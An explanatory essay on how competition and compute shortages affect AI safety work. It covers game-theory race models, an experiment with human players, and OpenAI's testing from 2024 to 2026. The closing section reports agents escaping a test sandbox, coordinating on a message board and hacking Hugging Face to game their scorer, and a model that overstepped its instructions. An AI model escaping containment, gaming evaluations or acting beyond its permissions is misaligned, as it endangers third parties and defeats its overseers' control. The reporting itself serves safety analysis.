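# The race between AI developers for speed and funding, access to compute, and their effects on safety

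## The two concerns and how to compare them

AI developers compete for customers, investment and the chips their models run on. Two concerns about this competition recur in debates on AI safety. The first is that developers rushing to beat each other do too little to check whether their models could cause serious harm. The second is that chips and data centres are so unevenly distributed that some developers cannot run these checks even if they want to.

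These concerns call for different remedies, which can work against each other. If the problem is haste, a limit that slows every developer at once should help, and giving more chips to a developer that is behind could make things worse by adding another competitor. If the problem is a shortage of compute, the remedy is more chips, and a general slowdown would leave poorer developers as badly equipped as before. Both concerns could also be right about different companies.

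Most of the argument concerns frontier developers, the companies or public bodies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Google DeepMind, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Developers are in a race when each gains from being ahead of the others and so has a reason to go faster than it would alone. The race need not have an end point: *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes a "perpetual R&D race", in which companies compete to stay ahead of one another with no set goal. But developers have a reason to race only if being early brings some benefit. Latecomers to a market can often copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues concede that if being first turns out to be worth little in AI, companies have less reason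 to trade safety for speed.

### What developers spend compute on

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. The largest companies divide it between research and customers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference, which means running finished models for users. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference.

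Training includes a long search before the final run that produces a named model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's final runs took about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion the company spent on research compute in 2024. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and basic research. At Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers, final runs took about 12 and 23 percent. So when a safety researcher asks for chips, the alternative use is probably another experiment, and a manager can choose between them week by week without announcing anything.

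Safety work uses both research and inference compute. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and training it to behave take research compute. Automated monitors that watch a model while it works take inference compute. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts this at roughly 20 percent of the compute being monitored. Epoch AI's breakdowns of company spending have no separate line for safety, so outsiders have to infer how much companies spend on it.

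### The four inputs of safety investment

Safety investment is the money, staff, compute and calendar time that a developer devotes to preventing its models from doing serious harm and checking that they don't. A company can provide plenty of one and little of another. Staff may be the scarcest. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, though this is a columnist's rough estimate and depends on which jobs count as safety work.

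Of a developer's inputs, calendar time is the hardest to buy. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it tightened its safeguards, and buying more chips would not have recovered those weeks. The corresponding measure is release speed, which is how quickly a developer moves from a trained model to its use by customers or by its own staff. The definition includes use by staff because a model that can run code and reach the internet can do damage before any customer uses it.

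The distinction between time and compute matters because a race can mainly reduce the time available for safety work, while a shortage of chips can mainly reduce the compute. A developer with billions of dollars' worth of chips can pay for every test it wants and still lose ground if a rival launches during the three weeks it waits for results. Even a developer with no close rival, and so no need to hurry, may have too few chips to monitor its model properly.

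How much a shortage matters depends on the kind of cost. The cost of monitoring grows with use, so it takes roughly the same share of a large developer's budget as of a small one's. A fixed set of tests costs every developer the same amount, so it takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. Suppose a set of tests takes $10 million of compute. That is 0.2 percent of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. On Denain and Wu's figures for twelve-month periods in 2024 and 2025, it is nearly 5 percent of Z.ai's $216 million and 7 percent of MiniMax's $141 million.

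Whether safety tests lack time or chips is only a rough guide to the cause, because rivalry can also pull chips away from safety teams, and a developer with few chips needs more days to finish the same tests. Still, hurried tests at a company with plenty of chips suggest rivalry, and missing tests at an institution with no deadline suggest a shortage of chips.

### Two claims that could be false

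Economists have long known both ideas. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI competition, treats competitive underinvestment in safety and the trade-off between compute and safety as familiar mechanisms. It is less clear how large the effects are in practice and who is affected.

The concern about racing can be tested as the claim that a developer facing closer rivals or heavier funding pressure does less safety work than it otherwise would. Funding pressure here means the need to satisfy investors or lenders to keep paying for growth. In most industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies to make safe products. Askell and colleagues argue that this push is weaker in AI, partly because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is. Companies also have too little reason to prevent harm to people who never bought the product.

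That claim is false if developers maintain or increase their safety work as rivals catch up. They might have good reason to, since business customers may pay for reliability and one bad accident could harm a company more than a month's delay would. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, accepts that competition can create pressure to take risks but denies that it always reduces safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome.

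The worry about shortage becomes the claim that a developer with less compute does less safety work than it otherwise would. This claim is false if developers that obtain more chips use them all to build stronger models and serve more customers, and do no more safety work than before. It also fails wherever the neglected work needed hardly any chips. A safety framework, a published policy on which tests and safeguards a developer will apply as its models become more capable, mostly requires staff and willingness. Yet the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, urged four of the nine developers it graded to publish a full framework: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral.

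In both claims, "less" could mean a smaller amount or a smaller share, and the two can differ because the industry is growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company growing at that rate could use ten times as much compute for safety and still give safety a smaller share of the total. Neither the amount nor the share is the right measure by itself, since stronger models also need more checking.

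### Three questions for every case

Both claims compare a developer with itself in other circumstances, which nobody can observe. Comparing developers with one another is a poor substitute. The Future of Life Institute's grades of July 2026 offer mixed support for the claim about shortage. The top four places went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, all among the five developers that Epoch AI thinks probably have the most compute, but the fifth, Elon Musk's xAI, received an F and finished below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. The companies at the top and bottom also differ in more than compute, including their home countries and their founders' beliefs about the danger. Many of the grades reward disclosure and good governance, which require little compute.

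A change inside one developer is usually better evidence, provided that it comes with answers to three questions.

1. What changed in safety work? A good answer names the input and gives a before and an after: days of testing, people on a team, a share of chips, a promise that the company withdrew.
2. What evidence ties the change to rivalry, funding or compute? Internal documents and a company's own stated reasons count for more than two events that happen to fall in the same month. Former employees know things that outsiders do not, though some of them left angry.
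3. What else could explain it? Better software can shorten a test without weakening it. Managers can lose faith in a line of research, and a new law can force a change that the company then presents as its own idea.

The effects of funding and compute are particularly hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) points out that the largest developers now plan data centres that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits. A company short of chips is therefore often seeking investment too, and investors like to back a leader. If its safety work then shrinks, either the race for funding or the shortage of chips could explain it.

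### How much compute there is, and who has it

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a running series of short findings. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. The largest operating data centre by power in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at 1,037 megawatts, more than the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Colossus 2, owned by Musk's SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, came second with 946 megawatts. This order is uncertain, because about a fifth of such estimates are off by more than a factor of 1.4, and another Epoch AI report from the same month, which compares computing capacity instead of power, calls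 Colossus 2 the largest in the world.

These sites serve very few companies. Still, Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest probably ran smaller developers' models and other systems, such as those that choose advertisements and posts on social media. Among the five, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and xAI about 615,000.

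Even a developer with "ample" compute can have less than it could use. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the biggest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion during the year and that the industry was still not buying enough compute to meet demand. So when even the richest developer runs a safety test, it uses chips that could have served paying customers.

### A grid for the cases

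The cases differ in the strength of the race and the developer's access to compute. A race is strong when a developer has rivals within months of it and customers or investors who might switch to them. Compute is ample when a developer can buy or rent it on roughly the scale of the five leaders.

| | Ample compute | Scarce compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong race** | OpenAI's safety testing before release, 2024 to 2026; OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute to safety research; Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause; funding rounds and stock listings at both companies; xAI | Chinese developers under US chip controls |
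| **Weak race** | No current developer | Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions built; countries with few data centres |

The empty cell makes the claim about racing harder to test. The cleanest test would compare a hurried developer that has plenty of chips with an unhurried one that also has plenty, and no developer of the second kind exists at present. A developer with a very long lead, meaning the number of months it is ahead of the next most capable one, might qualify. Askell and colleagues note that the further ahead the front-runner is, the less reason it has to give up safety for speed. Mathematical models can represent an unhurried developer because the people who build them can leave out its rivals. The 2026 proposals for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, are in effect an attempt to put real companies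 in that position.

Comparing developers across the top row is difficult for a different reason. American and Chinese developers both race and differ greatly in compute, but they also answer to different governments and publish different information about themselves, so a gap in their safety work may not come from the difference in compute. The Swiss case is useful because the makers of Apertus had no need to beat a competitor to market, so haste is unlikely to explain anything they left undone.

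### The main camps

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that by July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing development, because "intense competitive pressure" keeps any one company from slowing alone. Their opponents say that the economy depends too much on AI, and that China would take the lead if only American companies slowed. Supporters of export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips and remote computing power abroad, want to protect that lead by keeping Chinese developers short of compute. Advocates of public compute want governments to provide chips for universities, small companies and countries that cannot buy enough of their own. Others would change what competition rewards. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from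 Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, proposed an insurance company that AI developers would own jointly and use to police each other.

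## Models of the race and an experiment with human players

Economists turn to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, because there is no unhurried, well-equipped developer to observe. They write down what each developer gains from speed and what it risks, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer would gain by departing alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. Two developers may each prefer that both go slowly and still race, because each would lose by slowing down alone.

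### Teams that trade safety for speed

Much of this work goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between zero and a maximum, μ, then picks a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster. The model uses "enmity" to mean how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

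A team that cuts its safety a little is more likely to win but faces more danger if it does. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, these effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where μ is the spread of capability, e is enmity and n is the number of teams. The level is capped at 1, which means full precautions. More teams or greater enmity lowers it, and a wide spread of capability raises it because cutting safety then rarely changes who wins.

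In the model, the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about their capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity and μ = 2, meaning that the spread in capability is twice what a team can gain by dropping every precaution. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster is zero. If each knows only its own, the chance is 33 percent, because a team that knows it is weak will cut precautions. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 42 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay ahead. With five teams, the chances in these three cases are 60, 67 and 67 percent.

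Armstrong and colleagues found exceptions to both results. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot for winning, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be one of the weak teams that skimp on safety. And when hostility is low and skimping on safety greatly improves a team's chance of winning, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

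The teams in this model choose only once, so none of them can react to a rival cutting corners or offer to slow down if the others do. Advocates of pacing hope for that kind of conditional restraint.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can change speed at any moment and see each other's changes. Each firm's speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (its maximum), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that safety research and institutions are ready to handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

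There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it passes the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has happened yet. The hazard may grow with the distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

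For example, suppose that g = 0.5 and α − β = 0.1, with time measured in years, and that the firms discount future profits at 12 percent a year. Both start at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If both pace, advancing exactly as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year with no hazard. Pacing is then worth 1/(0.12 − 0.05), or about 14.3 times current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year, but the hazard acts as an extra discount, so racing is worth 1/(0.02 + hazard) times current annual profit, which would be 50 times with no hazard. The two values are equal at a hazard of 0.05, and above that pacing is worth more to both firms.

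This compares only joint payoffs, which do not determine what each firm will do by itself. Fudenberg and Koh derive two cut-offs for the firms' individual choices. The lower one, (1 − g)(α − β), is 0.05 in the example and matches the joint comparison. The upper one, (1 − g)α, depends on α itself and not only on α − β. With α = 0.3 and β = 0.2, it is 0.15.

| Hazard per year | Value of racing together | Value of pacing together | What can be an equilibrium |
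|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 20 | 14.3 | Only racing |
| 0.10 | 8.3 | 14.3 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 4.5 | 14.3 | Only pacing |

Values are multiples of current annual profit.

Below the lower cut-off, permanent pacing fails because a firm that races alone gets at least as much as it would if both firms raced. The hazard it faces is the same in both cases, and its rival can't be more advanced than it would be if it raced too.

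Between the cut-offs, a firm does best to match its rival's strategy, whether the rival always races or follows the pacing strategy. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind catches up, a firm that is ahead eventually waits, and level firms advance with the threshold. Both firms would rather they both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that if a firm with a small lead slows down and lets its rival draw level, but the rival keeps racing, the firm ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start. That small loss is enough to make racing the better choice against such a rival.

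Above the upper cut-off, the danger is so great that a leader gains by staying at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down. Permanent racing therefore cannot be an equilibrium.

The middle region has a width of (1 − g)β, so it exists only because one firm's progress takes profit from the other. If β were close to zero, firms would race when racing benefited them both and pace when it did not.

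Faster safety progress lowers both cut-offs. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, they fall to 0.02 and 0.06, and only pacing remains at a hazard of 0.10. Patience also favours pacing, provided that the hazard grows as capability moves further from the threshold. This suggests that funding pressure could feed a race, because a company that must show investors quick growth behaves like an impatient firm. In the example, the hazard is constant, so the discount rate does not affect the cut-offs.

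Even under the pacing strategy, the leader does not always hold back. If it is already far above the threshold, it keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would sacrifice too much growth and leave it exposed to the hazard in the meantime. The firms choose only how fast to build and cannot speed up safety research themselves, so the model is about release speed and calendar time more than safety budgets.

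### What rivals can see of each other

Companies train and use models internally before the public sees them. To represent this, Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it. A firm can race in secret for the length of the lag and build a lead before its rival finds out. Below the lower cut-off, pacing remains impossible. Between the two cut-offs, it is possible only if the lag is short enough. At or above the upper cut-off, it is possible however long the lag is.

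In the example, with a hazard of 0.06, the longest tolerable lag under their formula is about 17 months. If each firm's progress takes more from the other (α = 0.6 and β = 0.5), the limit drops to between six and seven months. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance to outside evaluators who work inside the company. However, this version assumes that a capability creates no danger while only the firm's own staff are using it, which is doubtful.

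Knowing more about rivals raises the danger in the model by Armstrong and colleagues but reduces it in the newer one. In the older model, a team can use the knowledge only to adjust its single choice of precautions, so it takes fewer when a rival is close. In the newer model, a firm can respond if its rival breaks away, and the prospect of that response deters both firms from doing so.

An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), starts from an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In the paper's model, each firm can stop only once, permanently, and learns only after a random delay that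 the other has stopped. Although faster detection can still backfire, when the delay is long there can be an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster strikes, even where they would certainly stop if each could see immediately whether the other had stopped.

Trust also matters, because a rival might be a firm that will never stop. If firms think this likely enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If they have a lot of trust, two rational firms will very probably stop. With moderate trust, they may both stop at once or race to the end. Quicker news that a rival has stopped can do harm in this middle case, because a firm then loses less by waiting and prefers to see the other stop first. In one worked example, the firms can no longer agree to stop together once the average delay in getting this news falls below about 2.3 units of time, and neither becomes willing to stop first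 until it falls below about 0.6.

### Three labs and a prize

These models explain how firms can end up in a race that both regret, but not how much time would be lost to such a race. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. His model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute for research on capabilities. Another 5 percent goes to safety and the rest to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize. Finishing a year ahead of a rival multiplies a lab's odds of winning against that rival by 2.5.

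Gan compares the race with a common rule that limits every developer. He sets the limit at the research share that would maximize the labs' combined earnings. He also removes the causes of the race one at a time.

| | Compute for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
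| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to the 3.1 percent share.

The 75 percent and the 18 months are assumptions, not forecasts. Gan took them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose to spend half their compute on research. In the model, if a race were that fast and that dangerous, the same labs would take 69 months under a common rule. They would spend only 0.06 percent of their compute on research, which is close to a halt. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

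To explain why the labs race, Gan works out how much hazard an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the threshold is 0.25 percent, the monthly rate at which the labs discount the future. For a racing lab, it is 8.3 percent. Half a percentage point of the difference arises because each lab counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, since the rest falls on its two rivals. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the prize.

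It is harder to divide the risk itself among its causes, because they multiply each other. Removing the contest eliminates 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between the race and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39 percent if he first makes each lab count the full hazard it adds. The average is 65 percent. When he starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent, and the hazard that labs ignore becomes the larger cause.

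So the contest is mainly to blame only if the danger is high. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume such a rapid takeoff. If the danger is below about 12 percent, his model cannot reproduce the assumed race with any contest, because labs would go faster than assumed even with no prize for speed.

One lab slowing down alone achieves little in this model. If it cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the level under the common rule, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the improvement under the common rule. Part of the reason is that each lab sets one research share for the whole period, so it cannot slow down for a month and see whether the others follow, as firms can in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The result therefore applies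 to an unconditional pledge by one company and is weaker evidence against an offer to slow down if others do.

Larger safety budgets also help less than their size suggests. If every lab must raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, racing labs respond by putting the other 75 percent into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent for the same safety share under a common rule. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026, which lets each company choose its own speed, will not slow the race. But the labs in his model earn nothing from customers during the period, so unlike real companies, they give up no income when they move compute from customers to research.

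Full openness works as well as the common rule in this model. If every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so speed no longer helps to win the prize. Each lab's research also advances all three equally, so its effect on the shared hazard is in proportion to its effect on everyone's arrival date. A lab deciding whether to speed up therefore makes the same comparison as the industry as a whole. Gan writes that real releases fall short of this because companies publish late, keep some research private, and cannot stop foreign rivals from reading what they publish.

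The case for delay also assumes that labs use the time to learn about safety. In Gan's model, they learn something each month that makes every later system less dangerous. Without this learning, delay only prolongs the exposure to danger, and labs would not slow down whether they race or follow a common rule. If safety research makes little progress without stronger models to study, there is reason to doubt the 69 months.

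### An experiment with human players

People may not behave as the equations assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants, and paired them as rival companies. They analysed 338 participants in 172 pairs; the others had timed out, failed a comprehension test or dropped out for other reasons. The participants analysed had an average age of about 28, and 44 percent were South African.

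In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. If both chose safe development, each earned 1 point, and if both chose unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other 0.6. After the fifth round and every later one, the game had a 20 percent chance of ending, and games lasted 9.6 rounds on average. The player with more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

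Players who won or tied could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. One player's setback did not affect the other player.

Under these rules, a tiny lead is worth a lot. In a nine-round game in the 90 percent group, against a rival who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe earns 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from half the prize. A player who instead chooses unsafe in one round has a 10 percent risk of losing everything but otherwise wins the whole prize, for an average of about 99 points. But if both players choose unsafe in every round, each can expect fewer than 7 points.

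Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting any data, and the predictions failed. They expected players to make more safe choices when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but players chose unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. Players' willingness to gamble, measured beforehand with a choice of lotteries, did not predict unsafe choices either. In the 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, players chose unsafe 64 percent of the time.

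The researchers then looked for other patterns, so the result in the paper's title comes from an exploratory analysis. The clearest pattern was imitation. After a rival chose the unsafe option, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round more than doubled. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often than players who were ahead. In the fullest statistical model, each step a player was behind raised the odds by about a third.

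The evidence on falling behind is weaker. That estimate applies when both players had chosen safe in the previous round. It is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) if the model accounts for each player's first choice and not significant (p = 0.113) if it does not. The estimate reverses direction when players had just chosen unsafe themselves. This is probably partly because unsafe choices put players ahead, so those in front include the players most inclined to take risks. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that their results are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round on the next.

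The players' behaviour resembles what the models predict. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the firm that is behind races to catch up, and in their middle region racing is the best reply to a rival that always races. But every player in the experiment had a rival, and the researchers varied the penalty for risk but not the strength of competition, so the experiment cannot show how the same people would have played without a race.

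### Customers, courts and governments

In most of these models, precautions only slow developers down, and customers do not reward safety. Customers can reward it in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which Han also co-wrote. At the same speeds, its game has the same payoffs per round as the experiment, except that customers may discover that a product is unsafe and all switch to the rival. With these payoffs, if the chance of discovery is above about 58 percent, safe development earns more in a round whatever the rival does.

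This protection works only in a long race. In the short race that Cimpeanu and colleagues simulate, the final prize is equivalent to 100 points per round, while the whole market is worth 4. An unsafe developer that is discovered loses its customers for the round but can still win the prize. When the prize is too distant to matter, developers' choices depend on the market. Reputation should therefore restrain companies that are competing for next year's customers much more than companies that believe they are close to a decisive breakthrough. In long races where the risk is low, developers may even be more cautious than is good for society.

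Cimpeanu and colleagues also varied who competes with whom. Unsafe conduct fell markedly when a few developers had far more connections than the rest, and hardly changed when all had the same number. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators could change how a whole industry behaves by influencing a well-connected minority. But their simulations had at least 100 developers, and only a handful work at the frontier.

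Liability would make companies pay for harm to others, which the models mostly leave out. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also bore some of society's losses. In Gan's table, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 33 percent if each lab takes into account all the hazard it adds for the others, which is roughly what an ideal liability rule could achieve. Such a rule would still leave most of the prize for speed in place, and courts would struggle to enforce it for the worst disasters, after which there might be no company left to sue. The experiment gives another reason for caution about liability, since raising the maximum personal risk from 60 to 90 percent did not change how people played, though they were playing for only a few pounds.

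The players may also be governments. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the United States and China. A government has more reason than a company to care about harm to its citizens, which should favour pacing. But it may also regard a rival's victory as a catastrophe in itself (an enmity of 1 or more, in Armstrong and colleagues' terms), which favours racing. Public institutions such as the makers of Apertus have no market to win, and so no prize for speed.

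These models assume that the players agree on the size of the hazard, but AI executives disagree about it. In the example with two firms, a firm that puts the hazard at 3 percent a year will want to race even if its rival offers to pace, while one that puts it at 10 percent would pace if its rival did too. Outside evaluators could show each firm what the other is building without changing either firm's estimate of the danger. To the more worried firm, its rival would look just like the player in *Racing to Ruin* who never stops.

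## OpenAI's safety testing before release, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has close rivals and many chips, so if competition damages safety work anywhere, the damage should be visible there. People who cite the company as proof often combine the claims that OpenAI cut the time it spends on safety tests, that the tests got worse, and that competition was the cause. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a test can become less rigorous without getting shorter, and a company can be careless for reasons unrelated to its rivals.

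### From months to days

In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it launched that May, into about a week. Some employees told the newspaper they had felt pressure to meet a launch date. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had not cut corners.

In April 2025, the Financial Times published a broader account, in which eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. One current tester told the Financial Times, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less". Other outlets repeated the story,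 including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but their coverage adds no further evidence because it all relied on the same eight people.

The comparison with GPT-4 may also exaggerate the change. GPT-4 was a large advance over earlier models, whereas a company that releases frequent updates can reuse much of what it learned from testing the previous one. Comparing GPT-4 with another large advance would be fairer.

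METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. That is generous for an outside group, since some get no access before a launch. METR studied three ways the model might cause a catastrophe. It did not examine misuse or whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend (alignment).

The testers' accounts support the claim that OpenAI's testing got shorter between 2023 and early 2025. The four weeks for GPT-5 suggest that it did not keep shrinking for every tester and model. The figures of six months, a few days and four weeks do not form a trend, because they cover different testers and different kinds of test.

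OpenAI's release pace in 2026 is easier to trace than how long it tested each model. It launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, later that month, and it planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Gangwar (2026) called this "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. But a company can test several models at once, so short gaps between launches do not prove that the tests were short. The Next Web (2026) also reported that OpenAI had delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of its hacking abilities.

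### Did the tests get worse?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that its evaluations took less time because it had made them more efficient, partly by automating them. This is plausible for tests that use the same questions for every model, but less so for expert probing for unforeseen problems, which is hard to speed up.

The people who spoke to the Financial Times said the tests had become less thorough, which automation alone should not have caused. They described less time and fewer resources, and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. These claims are serious and come from people close to the work, but the sources are anonymous and describe a period of months at one company.

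OpenAI changed its list of required tests in the same month. The April 2025 version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, concentrates on three areas of severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had switched from required to voluntary tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. The company also promised to publish reports on how well its safeguards worked, alongside its existing reports on what the models could do, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

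By September 2026 OpenAI had added checks it did not have the year before. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before the company's own staff can use it, along with monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning. OpenAI also had people inside and outside the company try to get around the model's restrictions.

OpenAI also built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and measures how often it goes beyond what its instructions allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a rate of 0 percent for the new model and 48 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The improvement is large, but OpenAI had designed the test around a failure it already knew about. Later the same month, it found that GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned upgrade, was overstepping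 its instructions again.

The evidence that OpenAI's testing got worse is fairly good for early 2025 but much weaker for late 2026, when the company was testing for more things and its model was much more dangerous.

### The Hugging Face incident

The failure that led to that new test happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was safety-testing several models by measuring their hacking skills in an environment without internet access. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. Many of the agents escaped the environment, shared their discoveries on an improvised message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

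Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that roughly 700 of them had joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

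According to its technical report, OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On June 27 a security tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to the same kind of hacking test, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew of and restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own models four days later.

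The left-hand column below lists the causes OpenAI describes in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The right-hand column is an inference from OpenAI's timeline.

| What OpenAI found | Would more time have helped? |
|---|---|
| Monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on this test | Not by itself, because someone had to decide to switch them on |
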